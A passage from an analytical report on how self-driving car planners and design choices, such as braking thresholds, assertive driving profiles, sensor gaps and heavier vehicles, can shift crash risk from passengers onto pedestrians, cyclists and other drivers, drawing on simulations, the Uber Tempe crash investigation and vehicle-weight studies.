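The equality term can make the planner prefer a path that is worse for one person and better for nobody, which philosophers call levelling down. If the safest person's risk rises by one unit and nobody else's changes, the average risk rises by 1/n but the average difference in risk falls by 2/n, so the planner gives the riskier path a better score whenever wE is more than half of wB. The 2022 simulations gave all the tested terms equal weight, so they met this condition, although in real traffic few pairs of paths would differ in only one person's risk.

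The dissertation took its weights from an online survey instead. Participants answered nine questions, each a choice between two ways of distributing risk between two strangers, without knowing which stranger they might be. The answers of 247 people gave average weights of about 0.53 for total risk, 0.35 for the worst-off and 0.12 for equality. These weights avoid levelling down, which means raising some people's risk to make risks more equal without lowering anyone's. But 80 percent of the participants were men, most were young, and the sample was heavily German. The answers also varied widely, so the average is a compromise that many participants might reject.

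### What happened in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran three planners through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. Their own "ethical" planner was compared with a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk when scoring paths. The researchers compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The car's own risk was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner reduced the risk to third parties, especially vulnerable road users. In the simulated collisions, however, total harm to third parties was similar under the two planners. The researchers attribute this mismatch to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

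Geisslinger repeated the comparison with the survey weights and added planners that each used only one term. The table gives the total harm across all simulated collisions, measured on the scale from 0 to 1 before summing. The column for other third parties, who are mostly people in other vehicles, is his total for third parties minus the harm to vulnerable road users.

| Planner | Own car | Vulnerable road users | Other third parties | Total |
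|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Ethical | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

Harm to vulnerable road users was 56 percent lower under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, while harm to people in the car was 6 percent higher. Harm to other third parties was 34 percent higher, so the added harm from protecting pedestrians and cyclists fell only partly on the car's passengers. Total harm hardly changed. All these differences are small in absolute terms. The 1.91-unit reduction in harm to vulnerable road users corresponds to about two serious injuries in 2,000 scenarios, many of them built to be dangerous, so a few collisions could have produced the whole effect.

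The selfish planner was still much safer for everyone than the standard one. Avoiding collisions to protect its passengers also protects the people it would have hit. It produced no absolute risk shift compared with the standard planner, but it did produce a relative shift at the expense of vulnerable road users compared with the ethical planner. The simulation had no human drivers to compare with, so it can't show whether a selfish planner would make cycling more dangerous than it is today.

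The planner that added up everyone's risk did about as well as the more elaborate mixture. Compared with adding up risk, using equality alone raised harm to the car's passengers by more than half and barely reduced harm to third parties as a whole. Using only the worst-off term was worse for vulnerable road users than the selfish planner. A planner that ignores probability will accept a likely collision to avoid a slightly more severe but very unlikely one.

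Setting a maximum acceptable risk reduced total harm further. With the ethical planner, a limit of 1 in 100,000 reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, with little change in how it was divided among the groups. Tightening the limit to 1 in 1,000,000 raised total harm to 12.73. Geisslinger suspects this happened because the simulated traffic follows fixed paths and will drive into a car that slows down.

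He also compared the planned paths directly and could hardly see a difference between the selfish and ethical planners in any one scenario. Computing time would not show which planner a company used either. Calculating risk at all more than doubled the planning time, but combining the risks into an ethical score accounted for only about 0.1 percent of the added time. A passenger-only planner already must calculate most of the collision probabilities that an impartial one needs.

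### Risk as others see it

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, built a planner that estimates the risk of each possible collision twice, once from the car's point of view and once from the other road user's. The second estimate includes how well that person can predict the car's movements, since a driver beside the car may not know what it has planned. An "egoistic" version of the planner minimises the car's own risk cost, an "altruistic" one minimises the others' risk cost, and a "collective" one minimises the average of the two.

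The researchers ran these versions in 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 in merging traffic and 65 on a US freeway. They tested low, moderate and high levels of uncertainty about what the car would do next. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one lowered the risk cost for each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent and raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 percent. The altruistic version did worst overall because it put its own car at much greater risk without consistently protecting others much better than the collective version did.

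In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the other two versions stopped and let it pass. In a merging scenario, the collective car sped up to take a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and otherwise slowed down to wait for a larger one. Its passengers lost little time. At T-junctions, the collective car covered on average about 1 percent less distance than the egoistic one, and when merging it went slightly further unless uncertainty was high.

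These results support the broad conclusion from Munich that counting other people can reduce their risk with only a modest increase in passengers' risk. They come from a different kind of planner, but the evidence is not fully independent because both studies took scenarios from the same collection and used the same prediction network. The percentages describe a weighted and discounted score, not injuries. The scenarios also mainly involve vehicles, so they provide little evidence about cyclists or pedestrians. The finding about the altruistic version is still useful, because requiring cars to disregard their own passengers would be a poor remedy for passenger-first design.

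### Objections and weak points

According to Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) objects that the Munich planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these can directly oppose one another in certain scenarios. The planner's worst-off term illustrates the first objection. It takes an idea from the philosopher John Rawls about how a society should arrange its basic institutions and applies it to choosing a path for the next two seconds.

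Geisslinger accepts that the principles conflict and treats this as a reason to combine them. In one of his hypothetical choices, a planner that followed only the equality principle would choose certain and maximum harm to two people over a 10 percent chance of slight harm to one of them. A weighted sum can avoid such results, but only with suitable weights, and the principles don't determine what those are. The planner that only added up risk also performed well, which makes the extra terms harder to justify.

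The Munich planner calculates harm very differently for a cyclist and a car passenger, so Tolksdorf and colleagues go too far when they add that it ignores all differences between one road user's risk and another's. It does leave out how well other people can predict what the car will do. Tolksdorf and colleagues had no established model of this either, so they set the levels of uncertainty by hand.

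In both studies, the other road users do not react to the car. A real driver would usually brake for a car that cut in, and a real cyclist might swerve. Leaving out these reactions could make a selfish planner look more dangerous than it is. It could also hide a way of shifting risk, because a car that relied on others to give way would gain time while they did the emergency braking. The Munich group could not test its responsibility term either, because with traffic on fixed paths, only the car could avoid a collision.

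The prediction network is another weak point. Tolksdorf and colleagues noticed that it often predicted physically impossible movements with too much confidence, especially early in a prediction. When a prediction exceeded an acceleration limit, they replaced it with a simpler one that assumed constant speed and a constant rate of turn. The Munich simulations used the same network, so their risk figures may contain similar errors. A planner that gives full weight to the cyclist's risk will still pass too close if the network wrongly predicts, with high confidence, that the cyclist will ride straight on.

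### Planners that learn from data

Researchers wrote the cost functions in both studies by hand. Many newer planners learn some or all of their behaviour from data, and neither study tested one. How much of the simulation evidence applies to a learned planner depends on how it learns. Even for conventional planners, explicit formulas have not solved the problem of building ethical principles into vehicles' decisions, which *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) still describes as a challenge.

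Some planners are neural networks that engineers train to imitate recorded human driving. Such a network has no explicit weight for passengers' safety, but it can learn whatever balance the drivers struck between their own safety and other people's. If drivers tend to edge away from trucks and towards small cars, as in Goodall's example, the network may do the same. Human drivers have strong reasons to protect themselves, but they also dread killing a cyclist, so a network that copied them well would probably not behave like the passenger-only planner in the cyclist example. It might still favour its passengers to some degree.

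Other planners learn by trial and error in a simulator, with numerical rewards for good driving and penalties for bad. Engineers still write the reward formula, which serves much the same purpose as a cost function. If they set the same penalty for every collision, regardless of who gets hurt, the software in the cyclist example would learn to pass close because that causes fewer collisions. To find out why it did so, an investigator would need the formula used in training, since the finished network does not contain it in readable form.

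A company can also let a learned planner propose paths and have a separate, hand-written program reject the dangerous ones. The earlier reasoning about a maximum acceptable risk then applies directly, as long as the program checks the risk to third parties and receives sound predictions. Sound predictions are hard to guarantee. Geisslinger points out that a prediction network's uncertainty estimates depend on its training data. He expects the network to be less certain in situations that are rare in the data, which would make the car more cautious there. But Tolksdorf and colleagues found overconfident predictions, which suggests that a company shouldn't rely on that extra caution.

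Outsiders could still measure how a learned planner weighs harm to third parties by testing its behaviour. Suppose a tester simulates the cyclist example repeatedly, gradually raising the danger from oncoming traffic equally for the passenger and the oncoming driver, while the close pass still means 480 units of harm to the cyclist. An impartial planner should switch from the wide pass to the close one when the passenger and driver face 240 units each. A planner that switches at 80 units each is acting as if harm to a third party counted one-fifth as much as harm to its passenger, because 80 + 0.2 × 80 = 0.2 × 480.

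The test would not reveal the cause, because a planner that underestimates the chance of hitting cyclists could switch at the same point as one that gives them too little weight.

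## Which other design choices can shift risk without an explicit rule?

Engineers can shift risk onto people outside a car without writing a rule that favors passengers, or even thinking about favoring them. Several design choices besides the planner's weights can do this, and most look like routine engineering.

| Design choice | What passengers gain | Who bears more risk | How outsiders could detect it |
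|---|---|---|---|
| Braking hard only when the software is nearly certain | Fewer jolts and perhaps fewer rear-end crashes | People the software is unsure about | Tests with dummies; the time between first detection and braking |
| Driving assertively | Time | People on crossings, drivers who have to give way | Gaps left for pedestrians before and after a software update |
| Moving away from large vehicles | Safety and a calmer ride | Cyclists or small cars on the other side | Passing distances with and without a truck alongside |
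| Accepting weak detection of some groups | A cheaper car, or an earlier launch | Those groups | Separate detection rates for each group, at equal distance and in equal light |
| Expecting people outside to adapt | Fewer stops and a cheaper car | People who can't or don't adapt | Crash rates for those who adapt and those who don't |

These are possibilities. The evidence that companies have made such choices, and for what reason, varies a lot from row to row.

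### How sure must the software be before it brakes?

Detection software sometimes misses real people and sometimes detects hazards that aren't there. The journalist Timothy Lee, cited in Streetsblog (2018), says that more cautious software slams on the brakes unnecessarily more often, which makes the ride safer but less comfortable.

Engineers balance the risk of hitting a pedestrian against the risk of braking needlessly by setting a threshold. Suppose that failing to brake for a real pedestrian does $5 million of expected harm, and that a needless hard stop costs the passengers $500 in discomfort and risk of injury. Both figures are invented, and they ignore the people in the car behind. If p is the probability that the pedestrian is really there, the car should brake when p × 5,000,000 is greater than (1 − p) × 500, or when p is above about 1 in 10,000. A company that gave the pedestrian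 the weight of 2/13 from the earlier model of the firm would set the threshold at about 1 in 1,500. Its cars would not brake when p was between those two levels, although the code would contain only a numerical threshold and no explicit rule favoring passengers.

The best-documented case is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue at night. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software, with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did as the car approached her at about 44 mph.

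| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
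| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded its record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as something that had just appeared, although she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian because, the NTSB wrote, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". These were defects, and they did not benefit anyone in the car.

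The car's behaviour in the last 1.2 seconds resulted from Uber's design choices. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or for a change in braking more abrupt than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, and it did not alert the operator when that second began. After that second, it would brake up to its limits only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, so it would never brake hard just to make an impact less severe. Uber told the NTSB that it introduced the delay to keep false alarms from causing unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

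The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Removing the one-second delay alone would probably have changed little, apart from giving an earlier alert, because by then the software could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits. Not braking to reduce the severity of the impact mattered more. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking as hard as those limits allowed, starting 1.2 seconds before impact, would have cut the impact speed to about 30 mph. Uber later raised the limit on how abruptly the car could brake to 20 m/s³, which would have cut the impact speed to just over 20 mph.

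Uber's software also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it was driving. The companies said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber resolved both problems by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which command should take priority.

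Uber also removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, which suggests the trade-off was less severe than its engineers had feared. But it was now testing at no more than 25 mph and had improved the rest of the software, so the result may not hold at 45 mph.

### Did Uber do it for a smoother ride?

For a 2018 investigation, Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees of Uber's self-driving unit and read internal emails. In November 2017, a member of the product team sent round a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at a big year-end demonstration. The unit's managers were also planning a ride for Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who they feared might cancel the project.

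Two days after that document, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They gave safety as their reason, since such actions carry "real-world risk" if the operator doesn't take over in time and other drivers aren't attentive. One employee pointed out to the reporters that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. A few weeks later, the engineers restored more of the car's ability to swerve but not its ability to brake hard. (The NTSB's final report describes a narrower restriction, under which the car could still brake fairly hard after the one-second delay.)

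There is written evidence that Uber wanted a smoother ride and that its engineers restricted hard braking for safety, but only timing and the beliefs of unnamed employees link the two. The engineers' safety concern had some basis. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. It did not say how many of those followed needless braking, but a car that brakes for shadows puts its occupants and the people behind it at risk. The restriction is consistent with more comfort and somewhat more safety for occupants, but more risk for anyone in front of the car.

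Some of the risk to Herzberg had nothing to do with passengers. Uber relied on the operator to intervene, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. A few months earlier, the company had cut its crews from two people to one, which served its development schedule and, it said, allowed it to increase the number of test vehicles.

### Assertive driving

A few days after the crash, CityLab published a thought experiment about two invented companies. Wundacar's vehicles slow down near pedestrians and steer well away from cyclists. Farago's do the same, "but just a little less", and arrive a few seconds earlier. Customers notice, so Wundacar lowers its safety setting from 10 to 9.7 to compete. The police blame the victims for the deaths that follow, and the setting gradually falls to 5. Nobody in the story decides to make the cars dangerous. By the end, autonomous vehicles might kill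 10,000 or 20,000 Americans a year, still fewer than the 37,000 that human drivers were killing.

The story holds only if customers choose a service to save a few seconds and authorities excuse each death, and neither is certain. Also, in the earlier model, a company that fears losing its permit is careful around pedestrians. Still, small adjustments could add up to a risk that a crash-by-crash investigation would miss, because no single adjustment is large enough to stand out as the cause of a death.

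Tesla has sold settings of roughly this kind for its driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a feature called "rolling stop" that let a car go through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. It worked only if the driver had enabled it, the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was sufficient, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. According to Motor Authority, drivers enabled it by choosing a profile called "Assertive" instead of "Chill" or "Average".

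Tesla introduced the rolling-stop feature in October 2020 and agreed to disable it in January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature. The deliberate design saved the people inside perhaps a second or two per junction and made them no safer. Its conditions gave some protection to people outside, but only to those the software detected, so a pedestrian it missed would also lose the protection of the full stop.

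Removing the feature did not end the problem. Fortune (2023) reported a recall of all 362,758 Teslas with the FSD Beta software, in part because they might not come to a complete stop at stop signs and did not always follow speed limits. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, September 2026) reported that driver assistance was on when a Model 3 ran a stop sign in New Jersey and killed 82-year-old Stephen Field. This alone doesn't connect his death with any assertive setting, since a defect combined with a driver who failed to intervene would explain it at least as well.

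In October 2025, Tesla released a speed profile called "Mad Max". It promised "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing "Hurry" profile, according to the release note quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025) reports that Tesla promoted the profile for drivers who were running late. At 35 mph instead of 30, a car's braking distance and the energy it carries into a collision both rise by 36 percent. The extra speed raises the risk to occupants as well as other road users, but only the occupants chose the setting and arrive earlier.

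NHTSA said that it was gathering information from Tesla and that the driver remained fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. A week before the release, it had opened a wider investigation of 2.9 million cars with FSD, after 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Those reports came before the new profile, so they can't show its effects. Later evidence may be hard to get, and Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, ask how much the public can learn from redacted federal crash records.

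Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is a more direct test of the thought experiment because its cars are autonomous. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. One customer said she used to avoid Waymo for trips downtown but now uses it there without hesitation. She also said the cars sometimes pass so close to other vehicles that she notices from the back seat.

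Many of the changes seem harmless. Waymo's cars now cross a double yellow line to pass a stopped delivery truck, as most human drivers would. The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) describes cars that creep into junctions with poor visibility and nudge into left turns, both of which are legal. The reports about pedestrians are more worrying. SFist (2025) wrote that the cars had begun to roll forward when a pedestrian had nearly cleared a crossing. A man told Bindley that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front.

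These are anecdotes, and some complaints are older than the reported change. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarises a *Washington Post* journalist's recordings of more than a dozen cars that failed to yield when he tried to cross. Other incidents look more like defects than assertiveness. NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo cars that allegedly passed stopped school buses, and MotorBiscuit reports that the company said a software update could fix the problem. After a resident passed on a friend's story of a Waymo car that didn't come to a full stop at a stop sign, the company told Bindley that its cars are meant to do so.

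The documented motive at Waymo is therefore smoother traffic and a larger business. Passengers gain time, and nothing in Ludwick's account suggests that the company wanted to make them safer at pedestrians' expense. Assertive cars may even be safer for some third parties, since a car that hesitates in the middle of a junction can provoke drivers behind it into risky overtaking. Waymo says that over 270 million miles, up to the end of June 2026, its cars spared at least 841 people an injury. That total can't show whether people on crossings became better or worse off when the driving style changed. Traffic engineers could find out by measuring the time between a pedestrian leaving a spot and the car reaching it. If that interval shrank across thousands of crossings after an update, the company would have reduced pedestrians' safety margin to save its passengers time, even if nobody had yet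 been hurt.

### Moving over, and slowing down

In the patent that Goodall found, a car edges away from a truck and towards a smaller car. It could edge towards a cyclist in the same way. The road where Herzberg died, for example, has a right-hand lane 13.6 feet wide, with a 4-foot bicycle lane beside it. A car 7 feet wide, including mirrors, has 3.3 feet to spare on each side if it drives in the middle of its lane, which puts it 4.3 feet from a cyclist who takes up the middle 2 feet of the bicycle lane. If the car moves 18 inches away from a truck on its left, the gap shrinks to 2.8 feet, less than the 3 feet that many US states require.

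Moving away from a truck and closer to a cyclist offers passengers the clearest safety gain of any choice in the table, because the truck is the greatest danger to them. It is also more comfortable, as few people enjoy riding beside a truck. But the car could protect everybody by dropping back, letting the truck go ahead and staying in the middle of its lane, which would delay the passengers by a few seconds. Part of the benefit they get from moving closer to the cyclist is therefore the time they save.

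A patent shows that someone had the idea, but not that any car on the road does this. Cars can also move over to benefit people outside, as the Mercedes in Baldwin's test drive did for a pedestrian. Researchers could find out whether a given fleet moves closer to cyclists to avoid trucks by using a roadside camera to compare how much room its cars leave cyclists when a truck is alongside and when the next lane is empty. The comparison should include human drivers.

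The choice of speed can also shift risk to other road users. About ten seconds before the Tempe crash, the car began to speed up from 35 mph because the limit had risen to 45. The software treated the speed limit as a target, at night, on a road where people sometimes crossed. At 25 mph, the limit Uber later set for itself, a car needs about a third of the braking distance it needs at 44. An engineer can legally program a car to drive at the limit wherever the road looks clear, and most passengers would approve.

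### People whom the software detects less well

Poor detection usually harms passengers less than it harms other road users. Carmakers have a strong reason to fix a system that fails to detect trucks, because that failure endangers the car's passengers, whereas a failure to detect a child may leave them unhurt.

The Tempe investigation gives one example of how the choice of sensors can create such a gap. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but she becomes visible in the recording from the software's forward camera only about two seconds before. At the car's speed, the difference amounted to about 70 metres. The comparison is rough, because software can sometimes extract more from an image than a person watching the video. Still, it suggests that pedestrians would bear the risk if a manufacturer saved money by relying on cameras alone, since most of them don't carry lights at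 night and other vehicles do.

Small children close to the car are another group at risk. Two people told Business Insider that Uber's car did not always detect objects within a couple of metres, and a developer there worried that it could have killed a toddler in a parking lot. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the crash notes that the close-range cameras and ultrasonic sensors were not in use at the time. With cyclists, part of the difficulty is classifying them. *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety* (Borenstein, Herkert and Miller, 2020) quotes the engineer Steven Shladover calling bicycles "probably the most difficult detection problem" for autonomous vehicles.

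Borenstein and colleagues also raise the possibility that vehicles detect some skin tones more easily than others, by analogy with the bias others have found in facial recognition. They present this as a hypothetical and give no measurements from vehicles. Any such difference probably varies between sensors. Lidar measures distance with its own laser light, so it doesn't need contrast between a person and a dark background as a camera does. However, a system that combines the two may still depend on the camera to identify the object.

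An average detection rate can hide such differences. If software misses 1 percent of adults and 2 percent of children, and children make up 5 percent of the people it encounters, it misses 1.05 percent overall. A tester who looked only at the overall rate would be unlikely to notice that the software misses children at twice the rate of adults.

Gaps like these start as defects, which can arise without any motive, but they become closer to a choice once a company knows about them and launches anyway. Employees told Business Insider that Uber's engineers knew before the crash that the software had trouble recognising pedestrians and predicting their paths. Borenstein and colleagues suggest that such gaps can also develop more slowly. A vehicle can collect data about its passengers more easily than about people outside, so a manufacturer may keep improving passenger safety, which it can measure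 well, and neglect the safety of people outside.

### Asking people outside to adapt

A company can also leave its software unchanged and ask other road users to be easier to detect. In 2018 Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher whose fund invests in driverless start-ups, said his message to pedestrians was "Please be lawful and please be considerate". The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that driverless cars were supposed to eliminate traffic deaths, and that Ng now seemed to be saying they would do so only if people were trained to behave differently. Streetsblog's *Self-Driving Car Makers Prepare to Blame “Jaywalkers”* cites the precedent of the original jaywalking laws, which car companies promoted about a century ago to shift blame onto the pedestrians their cars were killing.

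Some requests of this kind are ordinary advice that might appear in any road safety leaflet about human drivers. The City of San Antonio's *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio* advises cyclists to ride predictably and signal their turns, and says that a marked crossing is still the safest place to cross. Borenstein and colleagues object instead to developers who make pedestrians primarily responsible for their own safety. They argue that when no human is driving, blame that used to fall on the driver can fall on the person who was hit.

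Herzberg began to cross from a median in Tempe where a decorative brick path looked like a walkway, although signs beside it forbade walking there. The nearest crossings were 380 feet away in one direction and 2,700 feet in the other. After her death, the city replaced the bricks with rocks and put up more signs, while Uber changed its software to predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crossing. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the point of impact and braked in time. The software change would protect people on every road the cars used, whether or not they obeyed the signs.

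Electronic beacons would require more of people. A cyclist could carry one on the bicycle or in a helmet to signal their location to nearby vehicles. Borenstein and colleagues accept that beacons could save lives and might even correct for uneven detection by skin tone. But people can forget their beacons, the devices can fail, and a visitor from another city may not own one. Beacons would also need funding and industry-wide standards, and they could expose people's movements. A cyclist with a beacon might also feel safe in front of a car that has detected the beacon but has no time to stop.

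Their most serious objection is that designers may come to depend on the beacons. Suppose a vehicle misses 1 percent of cyclists today. Then 70 percent of cyclists buy beacons, and the vehicle misses only 0.1 percent of them. The manufacturer responds by fitting cheaper sensors, which miss 2 percent of cyclists without beacons. The vehicle now misses 0.67 percent of all cyclists, a third fewer than before, but those without beacons are twice as likely to be missed as before. This is an absolute risk shift onto them, and the people in the car benefit from a lower price.

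## Have ordinary cars already shifted risk in this way?

Autonomous vehicles are too new to show how decades of competition for customers will shape their design, but ordinary cars have already faced that competition. Sedans and station wagons fell from 83.5 percent of vehicles produced for sale in the US in 1980 to 26.5 percent in 2022, according to *Vehicle Weight Safety Study Academic Report* (Raifman, Atkins and colleagues, 2024). SUVs took most of that share, partly because families expected a large vehicle to protect them. Economists call this an arms race because each additional large vehicle puts people in the remaining small ones in more danger.

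US pedestrian deaths rose by 72 percent between 2010 and 2021, from 4,300 to 7,400 a year, while deaths among motorists were falling (Tyndall 2024, *The Effect of Front-end Vehicle Height on Pedestrian Death Risk*). This resembles design C in the invented city, with fewer deaths in vehicles and more on foot. But large vehicles may not be the cause. Pickups could be involved in deadlier crashes because of how they are built, or because of who drives them, where and how fast. A useful study therefore has to separate the effect of the vehicle from that of its driver. In Tyndall's data, men were driving in 89 percent of the crashes between a pickup and a pedestrian, compared with 69 percent for all vehicle types.

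### Heavier vehicles and the cars they hit

The best-known estimate comes from White's *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (2004), which estimates that for each fatal crash the occupants of large vehicles avoid, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involve other people. Later writers, including Tyndall, often quote this figure as deaths per life saved, but it is a ratio of fatal crashes.

White's (2002) working paper of the same title explains the method. White used a national sample of police-reported crashes from 1995 to 1999, including about 136,000 two-vehicle crashes involving cars and 14,000 in which a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. The statistical model compares crashes that happened in similar weather and light, on similar types of road, and with drivers of similar ages. It also adjusts for seat belts, negligent driving and speeding by more than 10 mph. White attributes any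 remaining difference to the vehicle, although it could also include the effect of recklessness that the police did not record.

The working paper gave lower ratios, 2.6 for pickups and vans and only 0.44 for SUVs, which would mean that SUVs prevent more fatal crashes than they cause. The SUV figure looks like a mistake, because it is based on 4,167,000 SUV crashes a year, while a footnote gives 580,000. Using the smaller number gives a ratio of about 3.5. The sample also included only 16 crashes that were fatal to SUV occupants. The paper attributed more than half of all pedestrian and cyclist deaths to SUVs and light trucks, whereas Tyndall attributes 10 to 16 percent of pedestrian deaths to them. White's data probably point in the right direction, but the ratio of 4.3 is a rough estimate.

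White also explains why the average weight of vehicles is a poor guide to safety. In a hypothetical town with ten two-vehicle crashes a year, each crash costs $15 if both vehicles are light, $10 if both are heavy and $25 if they differ. Crashes then cost the town $150 a year when every vehicle is light, $190 when 40 percent are heavy and $100 when all are heavy. A mixed fleet is the most dangerous, and traffic would stay mixed even if every car were heavy, because it includes pedestrians.

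Anderson and Auffhammer (2014), in *Pounds That Kill*, studied the vehicle that gets hit. Its occupants don't choose what hits them, so their own habits are less likely to distort the result. Using three statistical strategies and holding the struck vehicle's weight constant, they found that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death by 40 to 50 percent. Their model also adjusts for the drivers and the type of accident, according to their article in Access Magazine, which notes that a Honda Civic has gained that much weight since 1981. NBER's *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities* reports that their data covered 4.8 million collisions in eight states, of which 0.19 percent were fatal. The extra 1,000 pounds therefore adds about one death per thousand collisions. They estimate that the safety benefit of driving the heavier vehicle is about as large as the harm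 to others, so the ratio of harm to benefit is closer to one to one than to White's four to one.

Newer work may explain part of the disagreement, because the effect of extra weight depends on how heavy the vehicle already is. Monfort's *Crash incompatibility between cars, SUVs, and pickups in 2017-2022* examined fatal crashes between two vehicles that were each one to four years old. Monfort works for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. IIHS's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025) reports the results as annual driver deaths per million registered vehicles.

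| Adding 500 pounds to | Deaths of its own drivers | Deaths of drivers in cars it crashes with |
|---|---|---|
| A car under 4,000 pounds | 17 fewer | Less than 1 more |
| An SUV under 4,000 pounds | 13 fewer | 1 more |
| A pickup under 4,000 pounds | Less than 1 fewer | 4 more |
| A car over 4,000 pounds | 2 more | 2 more |
| An SUV over 4,000 pounds | Less than 1 more | 2 more |
| A pickup over 4,000 pounds | Less than 1 fewer | 7 more |

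Adding 500 pounds to each of a million pickups that already weigh more than 4,000 pounds would save at most one pickup driver a year and kill seven more drivers of the cars they crash with. That is at least seven third-party deaths for each occupant death avoided. For light cars, the same calculation gives less than one third-party death for every 17 occupant deaths avoided. The pickup ratio is unstable because the benefit is so close to zero, and a slightly different sample might show none. It also leaves out passengers, pedestrians and single-vehicle crashes.

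Even the firm in the earlier model, which would accept up to 6.5 third-party deaths to save one passenger, would reject the extra 500 pounds. But pickups got heavier anyway, with the share of recent models over 4,000 pounds rising from 91 percent in 2011–16 to 97 percent in 2017–22. One likely reason is that the maker of a human-driven pickup seldom pays when the driver hits someone. Li (2009), in *Traffic Safety and Vehicle Choice*, estimated that a light truck imposes $2,444 in accident costs on others over its lifetime, in 2006 dollars. Another likely cause of the added weight is that people buy heavy pickups for reasons other than safety.

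Monfort's method does less than White's to separate the vehicle from its driver, because death rates per registered vehicle don't adjust for how far people drive or on what roads. The change over time is still informative. Large SUVs and pickups used to ride up over the hoods of cars in crashes, because their crash-absorbing parts didn't line up with those of cars. From 2009, under a voluntary agreement that IIHS helped to broker, carmakers redesigned the fronts of SUVs and pickups and strengthened their cars. In 2011–16, SUVs over 5,000 pounds were 90 percent more likely than cars to kill the occupants of a car they collided with; in 2017–22, they were 20 percent more likely. Owners of large SUVs are unlikely to have become that much more careful in six years. Before the redesign, these vehicles were a fairly clear case of relative risk shift, because manufacturers could have built them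 to do less harm to others.

### Taller vehicles and pedestrians

Extra weight matters less to a pedestrian, because even a small car is far heavier than a person. In a simplified calculation by Tyndall, a 2,000 kg object moving at 45 mph knocks a 70 kg object forward at 87 mph. Raising the heavier object's weight to 3,000 kg increases that speed to only 88 mph.

Hood height matters more. A sedan's hood is usually less than 30 inches from the ground, while a current pickup's averages closer to 45, according to Carscoops' *The Average New Truck Hood Can Floor Anyone Under 5-Foot-6* (2026). A low hood hits a person below the waist, and the body tends to roll onto it. A high hood hits the chest and is more likely to push the person down onto the road, where the vehicle may run them over.

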